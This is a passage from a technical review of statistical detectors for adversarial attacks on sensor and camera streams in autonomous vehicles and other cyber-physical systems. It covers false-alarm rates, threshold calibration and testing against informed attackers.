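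If nominal scores are independent draws from N(0,1), the best allowance for an expected shift d is d/2. The log-likelihood ratio of a score s with the attack versus without it is ds − d²/2, or d(s − d/2). Each step of the CUSUM adds s − d/2, which is this log ratio divided by d. Murguia and Ruths explain that the CUSUM amounts to repeating the sequential probability ratio test, which reaches a decision in the shortest time for given error rates.

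The statistician David Siegmund found an approximation for how long the test takes on average to raise an alarm. Let Δ be the average score minus k, and let b be h + 1.166, where the extra 1.166 allows for the sum jumping past the threshold instead of landing on it. The average number of frames to an alarm is about

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

The same formula gives the time between false alarms and the detection delay. For the constant shift of 0.5 on the driving camera, with k = 0.25, the average score on nominal data is 0, so Δ = −0.25. One false alarm an hour means 72,000 frames between alarms, which requires b = 18.2 and h = 17.0. During the attack, Δ = +0.25, and the formula gives an average delay of 65 frames. That is 3.2 seconds, or about 45 metres at 50 kilometres an hour. Individual delays would typically vary by about 30 frames.

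Reducing false alarms to one per thousand hours raises the delay to 120 frames, or 6 seconds. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds 18 frames.

A fixed window takes longer to detect an attack at the same false-alarm rate. For example, if a detector adds up the scores in separate 64-frame windows and its threshold allows one false alarm an hour, its average delay is 79 frames when the attack starts at the beginning of a window and about 101 when it starts halfway through.

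These figures depend heavily on the scores being independent. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9, a detector set to allow one false alarm an hour has a detection delay of roughly 40 seconds.

### A bias too small to accumulate

The designer has to choose k without knowing how large the shift will be. The table gives the average delay in frames for three values of k, each with its threshold set for one false alarm an hour.

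| Shift per frame | k = 0.05 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 980 | 5,100 | 13,800 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 65 | 110 |
| 1 | 62 | 23 | 19 |

Overestimating the shift is worse than underestimating it. With k = 0.25, a constant shift of 0.1 doesn't accumulate, because each frame adds 0.1 on average and the allowance removes 0.25. The alarm sounds only when noise carries the sum over the threshold, which takes about four minutes on average. A test with k = 0.05 would detect the same shift in 49 seconds, but it takes twice as long as the k = 0.25 test to detect a shift of 0.5.

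The allowance also reduces false alarms from small biases, which are common in nominal data. Fog that raises every score by 0.1 has the same effect on the sum as the weak attack, so in fog the test with k = 0.25 would produce about 14 false alarms an hour, and the more sensitive test would produce more than 70. Running several CUSUM tests with different allowances would cover a wider range of shifts, but it would not help distinguish a weak attack from fog.

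When the frame score is the chi-squared z, the allowance must be larger than the number of sensors. Murguia and Ruths point out that z is never negative, so if the allowance is too small, the sum drifts upwards on nominal data and eventually reaches any threshold. For the two speed sensors, the allowance must exceed 2. But an allowance of 2.1 would be too large to detect the growing attack, because the attack raises the mean of z only to 2.06 and the sum would not build up. Even an allowance of 2.03, halfway between the two means, would delay detection by several minutes.

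A CUSUM of the signed residuals does far better. The score for each frame is the sum of the two sensors' residuals divided by their standard deviation, and the attack shifts it by 0.245. With one false alarm an hour, the average delay is about 11 seconds, or 12 if a second running total is added to detect biases in the other direction. That is still slow for a car, because the predicted speed would by then be wrong by more than 20 kilometres an hour.

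### Counting signs

A detector can also find a persistent bias by tracking only whether each score is high or low, ignoring its size. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* introduces CUSIGN, which compares each z with a reference value, such as its nominal median. It adds 1 to a running count if z is above the reference and subtracts 1 if it is below, but never lets the count fall below zero. When the count reaches a limit τ, CUSIGN records a hit and resets the count to zero. A second count does the same for low scores.

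Hits are normal and not in themselves a sign of attack. With the median as the reference, each step up or down is as likely as a coin toss, and the average number of frames between hits works out to τ(τ + 1). For τ = 3, a hit should occur about once every 12 frames, or 8.3% of the time. CUSIGN estimates the actual rate and treats a departure from the expected one as evidence of an attack. The estimate needs no stored window, because each new frame moves the old value slightly:

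new rate = old rate + (hit − old rate)/ℓ

The hit is 1 or 0, and ℓ sets how quickly the estimate forgets old frames.

This works well against an attacker who keeps z just below the alarm threshold of a single-frame test. Those scores are all above the median, so the count reaches 3 every third frame and the hit rate quadruples.

CUSIGN does little against the growing attack on the speed sensors because z does not preserve the sign of the residuals. The attack raises the chance that z is above its median only from 50% to 51%. Applying the same count to the sum of the two residuals would work better, because the attack raises the chance of a positive sum to 60%. Hits would come every 8 frames instead of every 12.

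Counting signs makes the detector insensitive to outliers, and the expected rate does not depend on the shape of the noise as long as the median is right. However, a huge residual counts no more than a small one. The paper therefore combines CUSIGN with a CUSUM test, which limits how large the residuals can be.

Bonczek and Bezzo (2021), in *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, look at how z changes from one frame to the next. Their Serial Detector counts how often the change is unusually large and how often it switches between rising and falling. In a random sequence, three successive scores are equally likely to come in any of six orders, and in four of those the middle score is a peak or a trough, so the direction should switch two-thirds of the time. An attacker who holds the scores steady, or pushes them slowly upwards, will change this rate. Adding a constant to z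 would not, because the constant cancels when the detector subtracts neighbouring scores.

### A test with guarantees on both errors

Most guarantees for these methods cover only false alarms. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) also bounds the chance of missing an attack. Its detector, AD-CPS, raises an alarm when a reading is too far from a weighted average of the most recent ones, on the assumption that an unaltered reading should be close to that average. The designer needs a model of how the system evolves and an upper limit on the noise, but not the exact distribution of the noise or any description of the attack.

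The first guarantee applies to a clean reading that follows two other clean readings. It limits the chance of a false alarm to δ, a small number the designer chooses, plus a term that is small if the system settles quickly after a disturbance. Without the two earlier clean readings, a previous attack could trigger the alarm on a clean reading. The second guarantee limits the chance of a miss to 2δ plus another small term, if the attack's combined effect on the test exceeds a stated minimum. Das and colleagues leave out stealthy attacks that stay below the threshold.

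The constants in the proof make these guarantees hard to use. The threshold contains a factor k (unrelated to the allowance in CUSUM), which the proof sets above 6,400. With one sensor and δ = 0.01, the threshold exceeds 600 standard deviations of the noise, and the second guarantee covers only attacks even larger than that. In practice, Das and colleagues multiply the threshold by a factor they tune on nominal data, so the theorem no longer determines the error rates.

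The tuned version of AD-CPS subtracts the current residual from the average of the last 20. In simulations of a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, it raised an alarm on 82% to 86% of the attacked time steps over three runs, with false alarms on 1% to 2% of the others. A CUSUM test raised an alarm on 30% to 48% of the attacked steps, with slightly more false alarms.

This comparison provides little evidence about weak attacks spread over many frames, because the random part of the attack had ten times the variance of the sensor noise and many individual readings would have looked suspicious. Counting the share of attacked steps with an alarm also puts CUSUM at a disadvantage, since it restarts after each alarm and has to build up its evidence again. Das and colleagues note that CUSUM is meant to detect an attack as quickly as possible, but they do not report how long either test took to raise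 its first alarm.

AD-CPS is poorly suited to detecting a constant bias. Suppose an attack adds c to every residual. On the first attacked frame, the average of 20 residuals moves by only c/20, so the difference between the current residual and the average is 0.95c. The average moves another c/20 on each later frame, and from the twentieth frame on the difference is zero. At 20 frames a second, AD-CPS therefore has one second to detect the attack and can't detect the bias after that.

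### Comparing a window with clean frames

The methods so far require some knowledge of how scores are distributed on nominal data, at least their mean or median. A two-sample test, like the one *USAD* runs on videos, requires only a reference set of clean frames to compare with the window.

The detector sets its threshold with a permutation test, which reshuffles frames between the reference set and the window. Suppose three reference frames have scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two window frames have scores of 6 and 9. The averages differ by 7.5 − 2.33 = 5.17. If the two sets did not really differ, any two of the five scores would be equally likely to be the window's. There are ten such pairs, and only the actual one gives a difference as large as 5.17. The detector can therefore raise an alarm at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but it would need more frames to do so at 5%. With larger sets, it uses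 a random sample of reshuffles instead of all of them.

*USAD* applies this to the internal features that a classifier computes from each image. It compares how widely the features spread within each set, whereas earlier detectors of this kind mainly compared the sets' average features. It also adds random noise to each image several times and compares how much the features change, since adversarial images tend to be less stable. It then combines the two statistics, giving less weight to whatever they have in common.

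On small colour photographs with perturbations of up to 4/255, ten attacked images were enough for *USAD* to detect every batch at a 5% false-alarm rate. A test based on average features detected 29% of batches. Batches that mix clean and attacked images better represent sparse attacks and attacks that begin near the end of a window. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm on batches of 50.

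| Attacked images out of 50 | Average features | Spread only | *USAD* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 20% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 5% | 78% | 35% |
| 0 | 4% | 6% | 4% |

When an attack covers only the last fifth of the window, the test based on average features is no better than chance, and *USAD* misses most batches. Measuring spread alone works better here, but *USAD*'s combination of statistics is more reliable across attacks. Against a one-step gradient attack on a different classifier, spread alone detected between 53% and 81% of batches, depending on the perturbation budget, while *USAD* detected all of them. Adding more statistics doesn't always help. Adding average features to *USAD* lowered its detection rate on the weakest perturbations from 77% to 61%.

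A two-sample test ignores the order of the frames, so it cannot use temporal consistency. It also responds to any difference from the reference set, so dusk may set off the alarm if the reference frames come from daytime driving. *USAD* takes about 0.8 seconds on a batch of 50 larger photographs, which is acceptable for a camera that needs 2.5 seconds to deliver 50 frames. The spread statistic alone takes 0.015 seconds.

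### Are video frames exchangeable?

The permutation test is exact only if the pooled frames are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely on nominal data. Separate photographs drawn at random meet this condition, but neighbouring video frames do not because each one looks like the next.

Two unrelated nominal clips of 40 frames, one used as the reference and the other as the window, may show different scenes, such as a car under trees and a car on an open road. The real split puts all the tree frames on one side, while almost every random reshuffle mixes the two scenes, so the real difference looks extreme even though nobody has altered anything. If the frame scores have a correlation of 0.9, a permutation test on the difference in averages, set for a 5% false-alarm rate, would raise an alarm on about two-thirds of pairs of unrelated nominal clips.

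The video experiment in *USAD* shows no sign of this problem. It had an 81.5% detection rate and no false alarms, using 65 videos of people applying eye make-up or practising archery that were altered by the sparse attack of Wei and colleagues. False alarms were measured by comparing clean clips with clean clips. The paper's guarantee assumes independent samples, although the paper describes the frames as correlated.

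The absence of false alarms does not show that the assumption held. At the 5% level used elsewhere in the paper, a valid test on 65 independent clean pairs would produce about three false alarms on average, and none only 4% of the time. The paper doesn't give the number of clean pairs, so there may have been too few to tell. The choice of reference could also explain the result. The description doesn't say whether the clean frames came from the same video as the attacked ones. If they did, both sets would show the same scene, and the test would produce too few false alarms. A car has no clean copy of the road ahead to use as a reference. Archery clips also share more scenery than two stretches of road, and a statistic based on spread may be less sensitive to a change of scene than one based on averages.

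A designer can make the frames closer to independent by spacing them out. If neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, frames 22 steps apart have a correlation of about 0.1, but collecting 40 of them takes 44 seconds. It is usually better to treat a whole window of frames as one observation. The detector computes its statistic on the current window and on, say, 99 nominal windows from separate drives, comparing each with the same reference set. It raises an alarm only if the current value is the largest of the 100. This gives a false-alarm rate of 1% per window if the current drive resembles the recorded ones, however strongly the frames within each window depend on each other.

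### Matching the method to the attack

The table assumes that the frame score responds to the attack at all. A late-starting attack is one that begins partway through a window.

| Method | Sparse attack | Spread attack | Late-starting attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Misses it, since a few frames cannot form a majority | Good if the detector flags most perturbed frames; a weak attack needs a lower vote count | Delayed until enough perturbed frames enter the window |
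| Windowed chi-squared | Catches large residuals, less well as the window grows | Good for large residuals; poor for a small steady bias | Clean frames dilute the evidence, especially in long windows |
| CUSUM | Poor unless one score is enormous | Good if the average shift exceeds k | The best of these methods, because it needs no fixed starting point |
| CUSIGN | Poor, since each frame counts only once | Good if the attack keeps scores on one side of the median | Delayed while the estimated hit rate adjusts |
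| AD-CPS | Good for a strong change | Misses a constant bias once it fills the averaging window | Can catch a sudden start, but not a gradual one |
| Two-sample test | Depends on the share of frames perturbed | Good, provided the reference set matches the scene | Poor if the attack covers only a small part of the window |

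## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring the detector

All of these methods end by comparing a number with a threshold, which determines how often the alarm sounds on a drive with no attack. A published error rate that looks small can still amount to many false alarms per hour.

### False alarms per hour

The driving camera delivers 72,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame means 72 false alarms an hour. To get down to one an hour, the rate per frame has to be 0.0014%.

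Few published tests are large enough to show a rate that low. If a detector's true false-alarm rate is p, the probability of no false alarms in n independent clean frames is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. Sahu and colleagues tested 1,780 benign pairs without a false alarm, so their limit is 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour.

The real limit is probably higher, because a pair could count as benign even if its previous frame was attacked. The class sizes exactly match a test route with 445 moments, each appearing once with both frames clean and three times with a different attack on the previous frame. In that case, only 445 pairs resemble normal driving, and the limit rises to 0.67%, or about 480 false alarms an hour. At one pair per second, those 445 pairs cover less than eight minutes of driving.

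The formula also assumes that errors on different frames are independent. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of flagged frames, but it bunches them. Seventy-two flagged frames in an hour could be 72 separate alarms or four bursts of 18 frames. Bursts interrupt the driver less often, but they make a test with no flagged frames less convincing, because a short test can easily fall between them. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, show that very strong dependence can give the observed error rate a non-normal distribution, in which case the usual error bars would be wrong.

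Counting hours is safer. If bursts of false alarms are independent, T hours of varied driving without a burst give an upper limit of 3/T bursts per hour. Showing that a detector raises at most one false alarm per thousand hours would take 3,000 hours without any.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose that a car comes under attack once in 10,000 hours of driving and the detector catches 95% of attacks.

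| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10,000 hours | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 an hour | 720,000 | 1 in 760,000 |
| 1 an hour | 10,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 10 | 8.7% |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 1 | 49% |

Catching every attack instead of 95% would raise the share of alarms that are real attacks only from 8.7% to 9.1%. When attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate to anyone deciding whether to believe an alarm.

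Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and that only rare exceptions reached 1 in 1,000. On a 20-frame-a-second stream, even those exceptions would be in the top row of the table.

### Thresholds from nominal data

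The simplest way to set a threshold is to run the detector on nominal recordings and take a high quantile of the scores. Conformal methods make a small correction that guarantees the target false-alarm rate. With n nominal scores and a target rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α) in ascending order, rounded up. With 999 scores and a target of 1%, that is the 990th. A new nominal score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 possible ranks and exceeds the threshold in ten of them, so the false-alarm rate is 1% whatever the distribution of the scores.

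The false-alarm guarantee requires the calibration and test scores to be exchangeable, the same assumption that caused problems for the permutation test on video. With n calibration scores, the false-alarm rate α can't be set below 1/(n + 1). A rate of one false alarm per hour on 64-frame windows requires at least 1,124 nominal windows, ideally from separate drives.

*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) detects unusual driving video by altering the speed or order of a 16-frame window and scoring how badly a network identifies the alteration. The researchers had 13 calibration recordings of simulated driving and used only one window from each, because windows from the same recording are not independent. A new window's p-value is the share of scores, including its own, that are at least as high as its own. With 13 calibration scores, the p-value can't be lower than 1/14, or about 7%.

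To get lower p-values, the detector repeats the test with 20 random alterations and combines the results by Fisher's method, which assumes the p-values are independent. But all 20 come from the same window and the same 13 recordings. If they were perfectly correlated, an ordinary window would get the lowest possible p-value on all 20 tests 7% of the time, and Fisher's method would then give a combined p-value of about one in ten million. In an experiment with five p-values and a larger pool of overlapping windows, the false-alarm rate matched its target on average, but the lowest target was 5%, so the experiment provides little evidence about the rates a car needs.

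Video isn't exchangeable, but according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025), ordinary conformal thresholds remain nearly valid if the data are stationary (their distribution doesn't change over time) and only weakly dependent. A change in the distribution is the bigger problem. The remedies the paper reviews include giving more weight to relevant calibration scores, replacing old scores with recent ones, adjusting the target rate as errors come in, and treating whole blocks of data as the units.

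*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound on the false-alarm rate that holds even when the scores are not exchangeable. With equal weights, the false-alarm rate is at most about the target rate α plus the average of d, where d measures, from 0 to 1, how much the distribution of the sequence changes if the new score swaps places with an old one. If α is 0.1%, an average d of 0.05 raises the limit to 5.1%, so the guarantee is nearly useless at low target rates unless the average d is very close to 0.

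Even a valid guarantee on the false-alarm rate holds only on average across conditions. If tunnels make up 2% of driving, a detector could falsely flag 30% of windows in tunnels and 0.4% elsewhere and still average about 1%.

The guarantee also covers one decision at a time, while a stream requires thousands. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a running test that bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The test starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the next p-value will be low. On exchangeable data the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. One of the paper's bets multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p, so reaching 1,000 takes at least 18 low p-values, or about a second of video. But a dark street could also produce a second of low p-values. Prinster and colleagues note that the standard test can raise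 unnecessary alarms after harmless changes, and they developed a weighted version that adapts to mild changes.

### Weather, cameras and routes

A threshold is a quantile of the scores that one camera produced on certain roads in certain weather. Suppose the scores follow N(0,1) and the threshold allows a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame, or 72 false alarms an hour at 20 frames per second. If a new camera raises the standard deviation of the scores by 20%, the rate becomes 0.5%, or about 360 false alarms an hour. A new route with more trees, traffic or glare can have the same effect.

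Tests on single images show that harmless noise can raise the false alarm rate well above the one the threshold was set for. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measured how often an adversarial-image detector flagged images with random noise that didn't change the classifier's label. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms on clean images, the rate stayed near 1% for noise of up to 8/255 but reached 12.4% at 32/255. With a threshold set for 5%, the rate at 32/255 was 17.5%. The stricter threshold still gave fewer false alarms, but its rate was about 12 times its target, compared with 3.5 times for the looser one. *Provable Adversarial Detection* concludes that its detector does not mistake natural corruptions for attacks, but its supporting results are for Gaussian noise, which are weak evidence about fog or motion blur.

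Setting a separate threshold for each condition can keep the miss rate on target, but it can also produce many false detections. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) allowed a detector of ordinary objects to miss 20% of them. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night. Night-time thresholds brought the miss rate back to 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. The method also requires knowing the current conditions, and the team's camera-based weather estimators had trouble isolating fog.

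A test can correctly detect that data has changed without showing that an attack caused the change. *CODiT* separated foggy windows from clear ones with an AUC of 0.997, as intended, though neither had been attacked. *USAD* has the same limitation. When its two component statistics compared CIFAR-10 images with a newer set of similar photographs, they flagged 8% and 10% of unattacked batches. With the thresholds raised so that only 1% of those batches triggered an alarm, the statistics still detected more than 99% of attacked batches. Including harmless changes in the calibration data is therefore worthwhile, but that attack was easy to detect, and a weaker one might be missed at the higher thresholds.

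### Thresholds that adjust themselves

A detector could instead recalibrate while the vehicle is driving. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) analyses a threshold q that rises by η(1 − α) after each alarm and falls by ηα after each quiet frame. If alarms become too frequent, the threshold rises until they return to the target rate α. This reduces false alarms in fog, but it also reduces correct alarms during an attack.

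An attack that raises every score by δ causes about δ/η extra alarms in total, however long it lasts. With δ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, that is about five alarms. If the attacker reaches the same shift gradually over an hour, the five extra alarms are scattered among the 72 false alarms that a target rate of 0.1% allows in that time. The long-run alarm rate stays on target, so it does not reveal the attack.

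Suppose a detector must keep its false-alarm rate low whenever nominal scores drift by up to v per frame. Atarmla proves that such a detector has no useful power against an attack that changes the scores by up to 2v per frame, however large the total change. The attack could start during a harmless drift in the opposite direction, and the resulting scores would look like another harmless drift. Limiting how far the threshold may move from its original value limits how large a hidden shift can grow, but the detector will then raise false alarms when weather moves nominal scores beyond that limit.

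### Designing the test

Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split of frames or clips puts near-copies of the training data in the test set. The data should be split by recording, and preferably by route and camera as well. It also helps to count recordings when judging the strength of a result. For example, if a detector raises no false alarms in thirteen recordings, it could still raise one in every five recordings on average.

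The test should include at least one type of attack that was absent from training. In *A Robust UAV Tracking Solution in the Adversarial Environment*, Jia, Li and Yuan (2024) tested a detector for drones that follow a moving object. They trained on one video collection and tested on three others, but used the same two attacks throughout. Their results show that the detector works on new scenes, but not whether it works on new attacks.

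Tests should vary both the perturbation strength and the number of perturbed frames, down to the point where detection fails. Testing only with many perturbed frames can make the problem look nearly solved. For batches of 1,000 images, *USAD* detected 96% of attacks when 10% of the images were adversarial, 40% when 5% were, and 7% when 1% were.

A detector with a reasonable AUC can still fail at the thresholds that matter. One baseline in *CODiT*, a detector that uses optical flow, separated night driving from clear days with an AUC of 0.75, but at a threshold that flagged 10% of clear-day windows, it caught only 0.4% of the night ones. Results should therefore include the detection rate at an acceptable false-alarm rate, measured on realistic nominal data. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) makes the same argument about detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

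The rule for choosing the threshold also matters. Jia, Li and Yuan chose theirs by maximising the detection rate times one minus the false-alarm rate. Under this rule, 95% detection with 5% false alarms scores higher (0.90) than 88% detection with 0.1% false alarms (0.88), even though it produces 50 times as many false alarms. Their detector's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% per frame, which would mean about 3,000 false alarms an hour on the driving camera. The headline detection rate of 98.9% counts only attacks that reduced the tracker's accuracy by at least 10%. Across all attacked frames, the rate was between 88% and 96%, depending on the attack and the dataset. Both figures are useful, since missing an attack that does nothing is harmless, but only the second measures how often the detector catches attacks of any strength.

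Finally, the evaluation has to compare the detection delay with the time until the attack causes harm. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. Braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 12 metres, so the car has 28 metres, or two seconds, in which to detect the attack and start braking. The CUSUM test set for one false alarm an hour took 3.2 seconds on average to detect a constant shift of 0.5, which is longer than the two seconds available. An average delay can mislead if it leaves out attacks the detector never caught, so the share of all attacks detected within two seconds would be more informative.

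### Responding to an alarm

The rule Taylor and colleagues use to decide whether to keep a detected object can also be used to decide whether to respond to an alarm. Let λ be the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed attack, and p the probability that an alarm is real. The expected loss is 1 − p from responding and λp from ignoring the alarm, so responding is better when p is at least 1/(1 + λ). With one false alarm per 1,000 hours, 8.7% of the alarms in the table were real, so responding makes sense if a missed attack is at least 10.5 times as bad as a needless response. At one false alarm an hour, a missed attack would have to be over 10,000 times as bad.

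The right threshold depends on what the system does when the alarm goes off. Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe halt or a switch to a backup controller with precomputed safe actions. A needless halt does little harm in a car park but could cause a collision on a motorway, and someone who wants to stop the car would only have to trigger the alarm. Slowing down slightly is much less risky, so it can use a lower threshold.

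Replacing suspect frames with predicted ones, as Lin and colleagues did for game-playing networks, lets the system keep running. A false alarm on a single frame then introduces only a small prediction error. But at 50 km/h, a car that relies on predictions for one second travels 14 metres without using new sensor data. Jia, Li and Yuan instead reconstruct every frame, whether or not there is an alarm, so a false alarm doesn't affect the tracking. However, reconstruction slightly reduces accuracy on every drive. The tracker kept about 99% of its original accuracy on clean video and 96% to 97% under attack.

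Switching to another sensor avoids the suspect images, but lidar can't read the colour of a traffic light, so a car without its camera may still have to stop soon. *USAD* proposes slowing requests from the suspicious source, running defences that need more computation, or asking a person to inspect the data. These responses suit an online service better than a moving car.

### A checklist for a reported detector

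1. Convert the false-alarm rate into alarms per hour, and check whether it counts frames, windows or bursts.
2. If there were no false alarms, divide 3 by the number of independent hours to get an upper limit per hour.
3. Estimate how rare attacks are and work out what share of alarms would be real.
4. Check that the threshold was fixed before the test, using different recordings.
5. Look for night, rain, fog, faults and a second camera in the nominal test data.
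6. Make sure no recording, route or type of attack appears in both training and testing, or treat the result as applying only to familiar cases.
7. Find the weakest attack and the smallest number of perturbed frames tested.
8. Check whether the detection rate includes attacks that failed to fool the model.
9. Look for the detection rate at a usable false-alarm rate, and for the share of attacks caught before they could do harm.
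10. If the threshold adapts, look for a test with an attack that grows slowly.
11. Find out whether the attacker knew about the detector.

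## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks that took no account of the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) showed that such results can mean little. It retested ten image detectors against three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one who knew all its parameters, and one who knew its training method but had no access to the trained version.

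Six of the ten detectors did much worse than expected even against the unaware attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original tests had. None withstood the fully informed attacker. For example, two detectors trained to recognise adversarial images of handwritten digits caught at least 98% of the unaware attacker's images, but the informed attacker got past both every time with perturbations only about 10% larger.

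The strongest of the ten detectors runs the classifier many times with parts of the network switched off at random, and raises an alarm if the outputs vary too much. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of attacks made without knowledge of the detector. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed to evade it. Their second attack used a better objective and succeeded 98% of the time. Testing with only the first attack would have made the detector seem fairly resistant to informed attackers.

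One of the ten methods pooled evidence by comparing a whole set of images with clean ones. It failed to detect a set of 100 attacked digits, or even 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images, although the attacker didn't know about the detector. Later methods of this kind, such as those in *USAD*, do much better, so the 2017 results are a poor guide to how well pooling works today. But detectors still need to be tested against an attacker who knows about them.

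### Why a strong detector implies a strong classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a way to judge a detector's claims without attacking it. Suppose a classifier with a detector labels a clean image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version of it within a distance ε. We can then build a classifier without a reject option that withstands perturbations of up to ε/2:

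1. Run the detector on the perturbed image. If the detector accepts the image, use its label.
2. If the detector rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of it for an image the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the original clean image is within ε/2. Any accepted image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label must be correct.

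Nobody can run this search efficiently on a neural network, so the proof does not provide a practical classifier. But Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and the construction needs no extra data. A detection claim is therefore suspicious if it implies a far better classifier than anyone has built. He checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied such a classifier. For one detector, the claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9, when the best classifier reached 30% at half that distance.

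The same check works with newer figures. The robust ImageNet classifier that Reznik and colleagues evaluated labelled 62.3% of photographs correctly at a perturbation size of 4/255. A claim of 90% for a detector at 8/255 would imply a much better classifier than that. The comparison is valid only if the 90% figure counts false alarms and ordinary classification mistakes as failures, which a detection rate alone does not.

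The proof holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so x can be a whole video clip and ε a limit on the entire perturbation. It can therefore also apply to detectors that use temporal consistency. However, several of the detectors in earlier sections don't meet its conditions. A batch test that catches attacks on all ten images but misses an attack on one doesn't handle every perturbation within the distance, so the proof doesn't show that it can be turned into a robust classifier. An alarm that sounds 60 frames into an attack comes after the system has acted on perturbed data. The proof also doesn't cover patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size is not a distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

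If the detector can also use a lidar that the attacker cannot tamper with, the proof still applies, but its conclusion is unsurprising, because a classifier that uses the same lidar should also be hard to fool with changes to the camera image.

### What a test of a sequence detector needs

The simulated attacker must target the detector's actual decision rule. If the alarm depends on a running total, the attacker should try to keep that total low, even if a few frame scores are high. The attacker should also choose when to start, how many frames to change and how the perturbation varies over time. If the detector compares each frame with earlier ones, the test must also let the attacker change those earlier frames.

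The test also needs evidence that the attack was competent. One detector in Tramèr's survey reportedly missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks on handwritten digits, with up to 20% false alarms. But the attack's perturbation budget was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could replace a 3 with an 8, so the low miss rate shows that the attack was weak. A good way to check an attack is to raise its budget until it has to succeed, and see whether it does.

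Besides the detection rate, the results should include how much harm the attacker did before the alarm, or without causing one.

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvIT, the detector that warps earlier frames to match the current one, against an adaptive attack. The attacker had access to the detector and averaged over random transformations, which suits a detector that adds random noise. The detection rate stayed almost the same. That is better evidence than most video detectors have, but the test seems to have missed AdvIT's weakness against smoothly varying perturbations and flickering colour. An adaptive attack that searched over patterns in time would probably have found it.

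The adaptive test of *USAD* uses batches of CIFAR-10 photographs, a perturbation budget of 4/255 and a 5% false-alarm rate. For each row of the table, the attacker tried to fool the classifier while keeping that row's statistic small.

| Statistic | 10 images, unaware attacker | 10 images, adaptive attacker | 50 images, unaware attacker | 50 images, adaptive attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
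| Spread of features | 100% | 19% | 100% | 61% |
| Response to added noise | 49% | 39% | 100% | 91% |
| *USAD*, which combines both | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

Pooling helped even against an informed attacker in *USAD*, where 30 images were enough to detect every batch. This may be because it is difficult to suppress both statistics at once, or only because the combined statistic is harder to optimise against, as the randomised detector was for Carlini and Wagner's first attack.

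The test also covered only batches in which every image was attacked. Spread alone had worked better than *USAD* on mostly clean batches, but spread was also the statistic that the adaptive attacker suppressed most easily. An attacker who knows the detector and alters only a few images would therefore probably be much harder to catch.

Sahu and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know about AD², their driving detector, so its perfect score is no evidence that it would withstand an adaptive attacker. Trained neural networks like AD² were the least effective detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study, which is some reason for concern.

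### Attacks that keep the whole sequence plausible

An informed attacker could aim to evade every possible detector instead of a particular one. Franzmeyer and colleagues study this for agents that repeatedly observe a system and act on it. A trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's observations and actions. If P is the distribution of trajectories without an attack and Q the distribution under attack, an ε-illusory attack reduces the agent's expected reward as far as possible subject to

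KL(P‖Q) ≤ ε

The limit on how unusual the observations can look applies to whole trajectories, because each observation can look normal while the sequence breaks the laws of motion. A longer attack must therefore leave less evidence per step. Observations within the limit can still be far from the truth.

A small example shows how an attack can be impossible to detect. A system starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two-thirds of the time, and an agent observes the state and then chooses an action. If an attacker always reports the wrong state, the agent's expected reward falls from 1 to 0. But the agent now sees A two-thirds of the time, which anyone who watches enough runs will notice. Suppose the attacker instead always reports A as B, but reports B as A only half the time. The agent then sees A a third of the time and B two-thirds of the time, as it would without an attack.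 The divergence is zero, so no test on the observations can do better than guessing. This attack does less damage, because the agent still chooses correctly in a third of runs and earns 1/6 on average.

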